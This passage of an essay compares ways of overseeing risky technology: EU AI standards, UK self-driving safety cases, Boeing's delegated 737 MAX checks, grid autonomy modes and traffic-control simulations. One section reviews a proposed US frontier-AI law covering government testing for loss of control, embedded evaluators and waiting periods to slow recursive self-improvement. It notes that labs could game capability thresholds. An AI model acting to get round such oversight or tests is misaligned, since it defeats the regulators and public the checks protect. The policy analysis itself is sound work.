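The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority when a company follows the standard. An authority that doubts the company then has to show that the accuracy is not appropriate. Companies may still use another method, but they have to show that its accuracy is appropriate. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

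The standard matters a great deal because makers of most high-risk systems, including those for traffic and utilities, may assess their own compliance without an outside body. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, in a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a Dublin building. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, therefore argued that the public should know who writes them. It complained that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing them.

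The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman decided the complaint on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission does seem to carry out this review, since about a dozen officials went through every draft AI standard in February 2025. They can reject a standard that falls short of the law but cannot rewrite its technical content. Knowing who proposed a limit would help them judge whether it favours certain companies.

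The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that there has been little to review so far.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | Standards bodies miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| October 2026 | They publish the first harmonised standard, on quality management |
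| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as traffic and utilities take effect |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products take effect |

The other standards were still in development in October 2026. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission must still cite it before the presumption begins. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption.

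The EU postponed the last two dates by 16 and 12 months through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

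Postponement was reasonable, since companies could not follow standards that did not exist, but it sets a bad precedent. Industry supplies many of the people who draft standards, and if the law waits for the standards, slow drafting delays the law. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver, and companies that follow these get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission would then need enough experts to write the technical detail as well as review it.

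### The maker argues that its product is safe

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every platform operator be required to present a safety case to the regulator. Inspectors had been checking individual items, but the operator knew best how a leak in one part of its platform could set off a fire in another.

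A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe in central London by day". The company breaks it into smaller claims, for example that the taxi detects pedestrians at junctions, stops safely if a sensor fails and gets an answer from remote staff in time. It then supports each one with test results, simulations or operating records.

Even strong evidence for each part of a safety case can leave considerable doubt about its main claim. Suppose the main claim depends on 20 smaller ones, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This figure also excludes any danger that nobody identified. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod accident, proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for what could go wrong instead of defending a conclusion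 they had already reached.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, takes this approach and assigns responsibility clearly. It follows a report in which the Law Commissions, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, advised that a company seeking authorisation for a self-driving vehicle should submit a safety case. The Act requires the vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must also publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

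Each authorised vehicle must have a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its obligations. A person sitting in the car ready to take over cannot be guilty of speeding or careless driving while the car drives itself. The protection ends if they ignore a proper request to take over. A licensed operator must oversee any journey that has no such person. British police will therefore not have the problem that officers in San Bruno had when there was nobody to cite.

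The authorities can demand information, impose fines and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Withholding safety information from them or giving them false information can be a crime. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, much as accident investigators do in aviation.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The government began gathering evidence for the safety principles in June 2025 and for much of the remaining framework that December. It aimed to have the full Act in operation in the second half of 2027. It also planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. The government must consult the emergency services before granting a permit. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, such as Transport for London, whereas the Austin school district had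 no comparable power over Waymo.

### Boeing's staff check Boeing's aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new airliner, so US law allows it to delegate checks to people outside the agency. For decades, it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, and they dealt directly with the agency. In 2009, Boeing joined a newer scheme that let the company select and manage the employees who acted for the FAA. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

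The case for delegation was good. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than visiting officials could, and US airlines had an excellent safety record under both the older and newer arrangements. But the people checking Boeing's work now depended on Boeing managers for their careers. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the nose was very high, the engines produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Certification rules require the column to feel heavier, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

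In the original design, MCAS acted only if the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the air and pulling a high g-force, and it moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. It also no longer needed a high g-force, so one faulty angle sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Two uncorrected movements would take the tail close to its limit.

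Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Under the certification guidelines, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one must occur less than once in a billion and must not result from a single fault. The rating therefore made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. In 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, at least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result, and none reported it to the agency.

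Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as nearly the same as earlier 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The FAA specialists who decided on training agreed that the manuals need not mention MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these specialists about when MCAS could activate. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but the agency's key certification engineers did not.

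On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a reading 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a fault. That December, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

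The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up with the column. Pilots must train for it in a simulator.

In December 2020, Congress also changed the delegation scheme. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and give them advisers at the agency. It may not delegate checks on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, and managers may not interfere with the employees doing the checks. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

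A regulator that takes checks back from a manufacturer can still miss defects. From 2019, the FAA itself issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. One of these aircraft lost a panel in flight in January 2024 because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. Interior trim covered the bolt locations, so a final inspection could not easily reveal that the bolts were missing. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

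### What an authority needs when others do the checking

The FAA always had the power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but the officials who could have used that power lacked the information they needed. An authority needs independent expertise, access to data and the power to refuse approval, and the form each must take depends on the regulatory design.

| | Independent expertise | Access to data | Power to refuse |
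|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Officials who can judge whether a technical limit meets the law's goal | The evidence behind the limit and who proposed it | Reject a standard or write a substitute |
| Safety cases | Reviewers who can spot dangers the maker left out | Raw test results, software changes and operating records | Withhold or suspend authorisation |
| Delegated checks | Enough engineers to repeat any important check | Unfavourable internal results, and direct contact with the staff who do the checks | Take a check back or stop certification |

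An authority doesn't have to repeat every check. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer's staff approve 1,000 items and make 10 mistakes. If officials recheck 100 items at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake, and this may be enough to reveal that the staff are careless. If there is only one mistake, the chance falls to 10%. Random checks are therefore a good way to monitor routine work, but officials should themselves examine any function that could crash the aircraft.

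How the authority chooses and pays outside checkers also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally hired its own pollution auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund and rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most, but it is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when their income no longer depends on the company they inspect.

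### Human judgement in critical infrastructure

Another difficulty is that in power grids and water systems, the best division of work between people and machines can change within seconds. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for "bounded autonomy", in which machines act alone only within set limits. They expect AI to handle the ordinary variation found in its training data much better than an unprecedented cascade of failures. Their proposal has four modes, and one system may use several at once.

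| Mode | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Build in limits and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, and interrupt if necessary | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Managing a large crisis |

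The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows why a grid needs more than one of these. According to the European grid operators, less than half a minute passed between the first large losses of generation and the collapse, so nobody could have approved each response. The automatic defences disconnected customers, as they should when a grid's frequency falls, but could not stop the collapse, which excessive voltage had set off. Human operators then spent the rest of the day and much of the night restoring power, a task in which a mistake could have caused another collapse.

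Sharma and Pursiainen recognise that people may not cope where machines fail, because stress and a flood of alerts narrow their attention in a crisis. Operators therefore need practice in simulators. Citing recent technical guidance from international standards bodies, they conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

The proposal is conceptual, and its weak point is the switch between modes. A machine that has to detect when it cannot handle a situation may fail to do so for the same reason it needs help. Engineers could tie the switch to simple measurements, such as voltage or the number of unanswered requests. During San Francisco's power failure, a limit on the number of cars waiting for remote staff could have prompted Waymo to stop sending out more taxis before the queue grew long. Simple limits miss some dangers,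 so operators also need to be able to make the switch themselves.

### Dario Amodei's plan for frontier AI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a US law that would combine duties for companies, outside testing and government control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for frontier models, the most capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

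- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models for dangers such as loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
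- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also rejects self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The accord had led to no new laws or real enforcement by early December, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

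The plan provides the three things that the FAA's oversight of Boeing needed. Embedded evaluators would see unfavourable results early, licensed testers would add expertise, and the government could block a model. But if laboratories chose and paid the testers, the testers would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. An agency could instead assign them and pay them from a fee on all laboratories. It would also need its own experts to decide when a test result justifies blocking a model.

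The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. VandeHei and Allen put it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The difference between 14 days and 60 supports Amodei's case for a law, since a laboratory that waits much longer than its rivals risks falling behind.

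The rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in smaller steps. If the threshold were a 20% improvement on some agreed measure, five successive models that each improved by 10% would together gain 61% without triggering the wait. The law should therefore compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period. It would still need a measure that laboratories cannot easily game.

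David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that testing and evaluators are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but small companies cannot. If an assessment cost $10 million, a laboratory with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of that revenue, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

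That is a good reason to exempt small developers but a weaker reason to reject the plan, which is aimed at frontier models and would presumably not cover most of the "small custom models" that worry Sacks. But exempting companies by size would leave a gap, because a small company can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about such models. The law could instead base the exemption on what the model can do.

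Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason for Congress to get technical advice from people the laboratories do not pay. It does not make the proposals wrong, and some of them would slow Anthropic down and cost it money.

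Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but one policy scholar quoted by Stanton expects the Trump administration to veto it. For now, the closest US model is California's frontier AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain how they take account of recognised standards, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each developer largely decides what to commit to in its framework, so a developer that commits to little is unlikely to break the law by failing to follow it.

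## Whether central control or self-organisation works better

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that mixed arrangements could not work in the most dangerous systems, because central control and local discretion are incompatible there. He developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and extended it to other technologies in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

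### Perrow's dilemma

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room went out, suggesting that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only the signal sent to the valve. Another instrument made it look as if there was too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had foreseen how they would combine.

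Perrow uses the term "complex interaction" for cases where parts of a system affect each other in ways its operators neither expect nor quickly understand. In *Accidents, Normal*, he contrasts this with linear systems, such as assembly lines, where a failure in the middle has predictable effects. Systems also differ in coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to correct a mistake.

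Tightly coupled systems need central control because everyone has to respond at once and in a prescribed way. When a system's parts interact in complex ways, the people closest to a problem are often the first to understand it, so they need discretion to decide how to respond.

| | Linear interaction | Complex interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Central control (dams, railways) | Needs both (nuclear plants, aircraft) |
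| **Loose coupling** | Either works (assembly lines, post offices) | Local discretion (universities) |

Operators of a nuclear plant would have to follow orders without question and also depart from them when the orders don't fit the situation. Perrow thought no organisation could do both, so he called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning inevitable, even if rare. Looking back in The Montreal Review article *Normal Accidents*, he wrote that if such a system could also cause a catastrophe, "perhaps it should not exist".

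Perrow placed systems in this table by judgement, without measuring their coupling or complexity, which is a weakness of the theory. Engineers can also move a system from one cell to another. Air traffic controllers loosen the coupling between aircraft by keeping them miles apart, which leaves time to correct an error. A company can tighten coupling by accident. Waymo's taxis drive separately, but during San Francisco's power failure many waited for answers from the same remote staff.

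### Organisations that switch

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini replied to Perrow in 1991 with examples of organisations that seemed to do what he thought impossible. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, they drew on research in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at the Californian power company PG&E, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted.

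La Porte and Consolini's explanation was that these organisations change how they work as conditions change. In quiet periods, people follow rank and written procedures. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, and colleagues watch each other's work. In a control centre, others gather around a busy controller to look for conflicts. The lone controller in Zurich did not have this help. In an emergency, everyone switches to a rehearsed plan.

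On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that the Navy performs very well although half of a ship's officers leave each year and the crew has to rebuild its working routines about every 18 months. Long experience in the same team therefore can't explain this performance, and constant training is a more likely reason.

The priority rule for TCAS applies the same idea to machines. So Perrow's claim that nobody can combine the two kinds of authority is too strong. People can combine them if they know when to switch and have practised switching.

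But the researchers chose organisations with good records, and a good record can be partly luck. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested both theories on the history of US nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear explosion had occurred, but he found a long series of close calls. In 2018, a worn hook broke on a power line owned by PG&E, whose control rooms researchers had studied decades earlier, and started a wildfire that killed 85 people. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. This does not refute what the researchers saw, but an organisation can be very good at keeping the power on and still neglect its old lines.

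Switching also does little when nobody recognises the combination of faults. The operators at Three Mile Island had emergency procedures, but they misidentified the emergency.

### Central control through a network

Gene Rochlin, who had taken part in the carrier research, later feared that computers would destroy what made such organisations reliable. As Weyer and Reineke summarise his book *Trapped in the Net*, mainframe computers supported central planning in the 1950s and 1960s. Personal computers then let smaller units organise themselves, but since the 1990s networks have allowed managers to direct units that still look independent.

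A shop manager may appear to run the shop while a system at head office tracks every item and orders replacements. Rochlin blamed the pursuit of efficiency more than the technology. Once head office can see everything, spare staff and stock look like waste, but people need them when something unexpected happens.

Driverless fleets combine local decisions with central control. Each car finds its own way around a parked van, but one software update from the company can change how all of them drive.

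Weyer described a "double trap" that combines Rochlin's fear with its opposite. Self-organising systems may get out of control, and nobody may have the means to regain it. If authorities build in controls to prevent this, the controls may become totalitarian and leave people no room to experiment and learn. Car navigation illustrates the first danger, because a device sends its driver around a traffic jam without checking how the detour affects everyone else.

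The double trap describes two real risks but gives no way to tell how likely either is, or how much control is too much. Weyer acknowledged that there was still no theory of how to control decentralised systems centrally. He and his colleagues in Dortmund then tried to compare the alternatives in computer simulations.

### Match-day traffic in Dortmund

*Steuerung komplexer Systeme* ("Control of Complex Systems"; Adelt, Weyer and Fink, 2014) describes a simulation of traffic before a football match at Dortmund's stadium. About 6,750 cars enter the area, and each driver has three preferred car parks. Under self-organisation, the city's control centre only monitors traffic. Under soft control, it recommends routes to car parks with free spaces. Under hard control, it can also close roads.

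Staff at the real control centre helped define the types of driver. Stubborn drivers change their plans only if a road is closed or a car park is full. Others react to traffic jams but ignore recommendations, and the rest consider recommendations. In the realistic mix, 47% of drivers are stubborn and 24% consider recommendations, compared with 71% who consider them in the more cooperative mix.

The researchers ran the simulation 500 times for each combination of drivers and control. The table shows how much control reduced average travel time compared with self-organisation. The score combines average speed with how steady speed stays at bottlenecks, and a higher score is better.

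| Drivers | Travel time, soft | Travel time, hard | Score, no control | Score, soft | Score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mix | −21% | −41% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| More cooperative | −40% | −45% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| More stubborn | −21% | −43% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Both soft control (recommendations) and hard control (road closures) beat self-organisation on these measures. Recommendations worked well if enough drivers followed them, while closures worked better on stubborn drivers, who could not ignore them. The choice also depends on the goal, because with the realistic mix of drivers, the average driver arrived sooner under hard control but the last car parked about 6% later than under soft control.

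Soft control did not work better when every driver followed the signs. It then scored only 0.72, probably because too many cars took the same recommended route.

However, the comparison was unfair to self-organisation, because without the control centre's signs drivers did not know which car parks were full and might try several in turn. An app showing free spaces might have produced much of the benefit without anyone directing traffic. Delivery companies near Dallas similarly avoid conflicts by sharing flight plans. Adelt and colleagues suggest that the control centre's wider information may explain its advantage.

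### Tolls and bans in a model city

Adelt, Weyer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation of the Governance of Complex Systems (SimCo)*, simulated about eight weeks of everyday travel in a network modelled on a medium-sized German town. Residents travel to work or the shops by car, bicycle or public transport. They choose the option with the highest subjective expected utility:

SEU = p₁ × U₁ + p₂ × U₂ + …

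Each U is how much a person values a goal, such as arriving quickly, and each p is the chance that the option achieves it. A survey of 506 people supplied the values and a rating of each means of transport. The simplified example below is for the survey's largest group, people with no strong preferences, and treats the ratings as rounded probabilities.

| Goal | Value (0–10) | Chance by car | Car | Chance by bicycle | Bicycle |
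|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 4.0 | 30% | 1.2 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Fast | 4.6 | 60% | 2.8 | 40% | 1.8 |
| Eco-friendly | 2.8 | 20% | 0.6 | 90% | 2.5 |
| Comfortable | 4.2 | 70% | 2.9 | 30% | 1.3 |
| **Total** | | | **7.5** | | **9.2** |

This person should cycle. But when the researchers used only the survey answers, far more simulated residents cycled than people do in reality, so they added a preference for habitual transport. Suppose habit adds 2 points to the car, which then scores 9.5 against 9.2 for cycling. If a toll then cuts the chance of a cheap car trip from 30% to 10%, the car's score drops to 8.7 and the person cycles.

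A toll hardly affects people who care mainly about speed and comfort, and they keep driving as long as they can pay it. They value a cheap trip at only 0.6, so even a toll that removed any chance of one would lower the car's score by just 0.2 points.

In the published rules, soft control raises the cost of driving on a road in steps once congestion or pollution there passes 60% of a set limit. Strong control bans cars from the road at 80%. Both measures end when the values fall again. The simulation gave these results:

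| | No control | Soft | Strong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car use | 62.5% | 37.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Bicycle use | 31.6% | 46.1% | 41.4% | 49.9% |
| Public transport use | 5.9% | 16.5% | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Road capacity in use | 21.4% | 15.8% | 19.1% | 16.4% |
| Daily emissions, share of limit | 18.0% | 12.8% | 15.6% | 12.9% |
| Monthly emissions, share of limit | 33.3% | 24.7% | 28.9% | 24.7% |

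Adelt and colleagues conclude that soft control is the most effective. But tolls started at a lower threshold than bans, so they applied more often, and the experiment can't separate the effect of using prices from the effect of acting earlier. A fair test would start both at the same threshold.

A bigger problem is that the model replaces anyone who runs out of money with a copy of a randomly chosen remaining resident. Car use under soft control fell sharply after about a week, just as the make-up of the population changed. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from replacing drivers, whereas a real toll has to persuade them to drive less. People who cannot afford a real toll may lose access to their jobs or vote against it. The researchers acknowledge that public acceptance might be a problem.

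The published population figures also contain an error. The realistic population supposedly has 6,000 residents, but its five groups of 750, 450, 1,350, 450 and 1,500 add up to 4,500. The last group, which values comfort most and is especially attached to cars, makes up a third of the population if the total is 4,500 but a quarter if it is 6,000. Correcting the error may well leave the ranking of the four scenarios unchanged, since they apparently share one population, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The code is public, so readers can check the figures.

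### Whether the two experiments conflict

Central control mostly did better than decentralised coordination in the 2014 experiment, according to its summary. The 2018 paper recommends soft control, which is compatible with that result because both papers count soft control as a form of central control. In both experiments, some control worked better than none on most measures.

The 2014 and 2018 papers differ on whether soft control beats hard control. The 2018 paper says its results confirm the earlier ones, but in 2014 the answer depended on the drivers and on what the researchers measured. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because hard control in 2014 could include recommendations as well as closures. Its closest match in 2018 is therefore the combination of tolls and bans, which did almost as well as tolls alone. The goals also differed, since closing a road can get cars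 to a stadium faster without persuading anyone to leave the car at home.

Adelt and Hoffmann (2017), in *The “SimCo” Simulator as a TA Tool*, used the same model as the 2018 paper and found a combination of soft and strong control promising. The three studies come from one group and reach somewhat different answers, so none of them supports a general rule.

Two real cities also provide some evidence that prices work better than bans. When Stockholm tested a congestion charge in 2006, traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth, then mostly returned when the trial ended. Mexico City has banned most cars from driving one weekday a week since 1989. The economist Lucas Davis found in 2008 that the ban had not improved air quality, partly because people bought additional cars. But Mexico City's ban was easy to get around, and a better one might have worked.

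### When local information is enough

Traffic lights offer a better test of self-organisation, because each junction can have good information about its own queues. Under a method called max pressure, a junction compares the queue waiting to enter a road with the queue already at the far end of it. If traffic flows equally fast in each direction, the pressure is:

pressure = cars waiting − cars already queuing ahead

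Suppose 12 cars are waiting at a junction to go east, where 10 are already queuing at the next junction, and 8 are waiting to go north, where only 1 is queuing. The pressure in each direction is the difference between the two queues, which is 2 for east and 7 for north. The northbound cars therefore get the green light although their queue is shorter, and no central computer is needed.

The engineer Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that if any timing plan can stop the queues from growing without limit, max pressure can too. By that measure, self-organisation matches the best possible central plan. But the proof assumes that roads have unlimited room for waiting cars. Near a stadium before a match, queues back up and block the junctions behind them, so the junctions become what Perrow calls tightly coupled. A controller who can see the whole network may then stop cars from entering it.

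Better information can help people coordinate, but it does not settle whose goals matter. When drivers received real-time traffic data in a later experiment with SimCo, traffic jams decreased but emissions rose. The drivers were coordinating better for their own purposes, and a city that wanted cleaner air would still have had to give them a reason to care about it.

### From traffic jams to accidents

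None of these simulations can show which form of governance prevents more accidents. The stadium simulations use a standard driving model that assumes cars generally move without colliding, and SimCo tracks capacity, money, comfort and pollution. The stadium simulations covered about 40 million car trips but did not count crashes. If each trip were a mile long, human drivers would have about 150 injury crashes over that many trips, at the rate used earlier as a benchmark for Waymo.

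Less congestion is also a poor measure of safety, because faster cars hit harder. With the realistic mix of drivers, hard control raised the average speed by 27%. The energy in a crash grows with the square of the speed, so a car going 27% faster carries about 61% more. In 2020, Americans drove about 11% fewer miles than the year before because of the pandemic, yet road deaths rose by about 7%, partly because people sped on emptier roads.

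Weyer and Reineke also cite Perrow's point that operators often use a safety improvement to run a system harder. If better traffic control makes room for more cars, the added traffic can use up some of the gain.

The simulations are still useful for studying whether people will follow a safety instruction before a crash. The stadium model suggests that a warning that works when drivers cooperate may do little when half of them trust their own judgement instead. To study accidents, researchers would have to add mistakes, delays and contradictory instructions, such as a navigation device that sends a driver towards a road the police have just closed. They would also have to check the simulated crashes against real ones.

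Roundabouts allow a direct comparison of accidents under central control and self-organisation. Traffic lights control when drivers go, while drivers at a roundabout decide for themselves when to enter, giving way to cars already in the circle. The US Federal Highway Administration reports that replacing traffic lights with a roundabout reduces crashes that injure or kill people by about 78%.

Drivers' self-organisation only partly explains the safety of a roundabout. Engineers designed the curve to slow cars down and keep them from crossing each other's paths at right angles. Slower traffic loosens the junction's coupling by giving everyone more time to notice and correct a mistake. Removing the lights from an ordinary crossroads would give drivers the same freedom without that protection.
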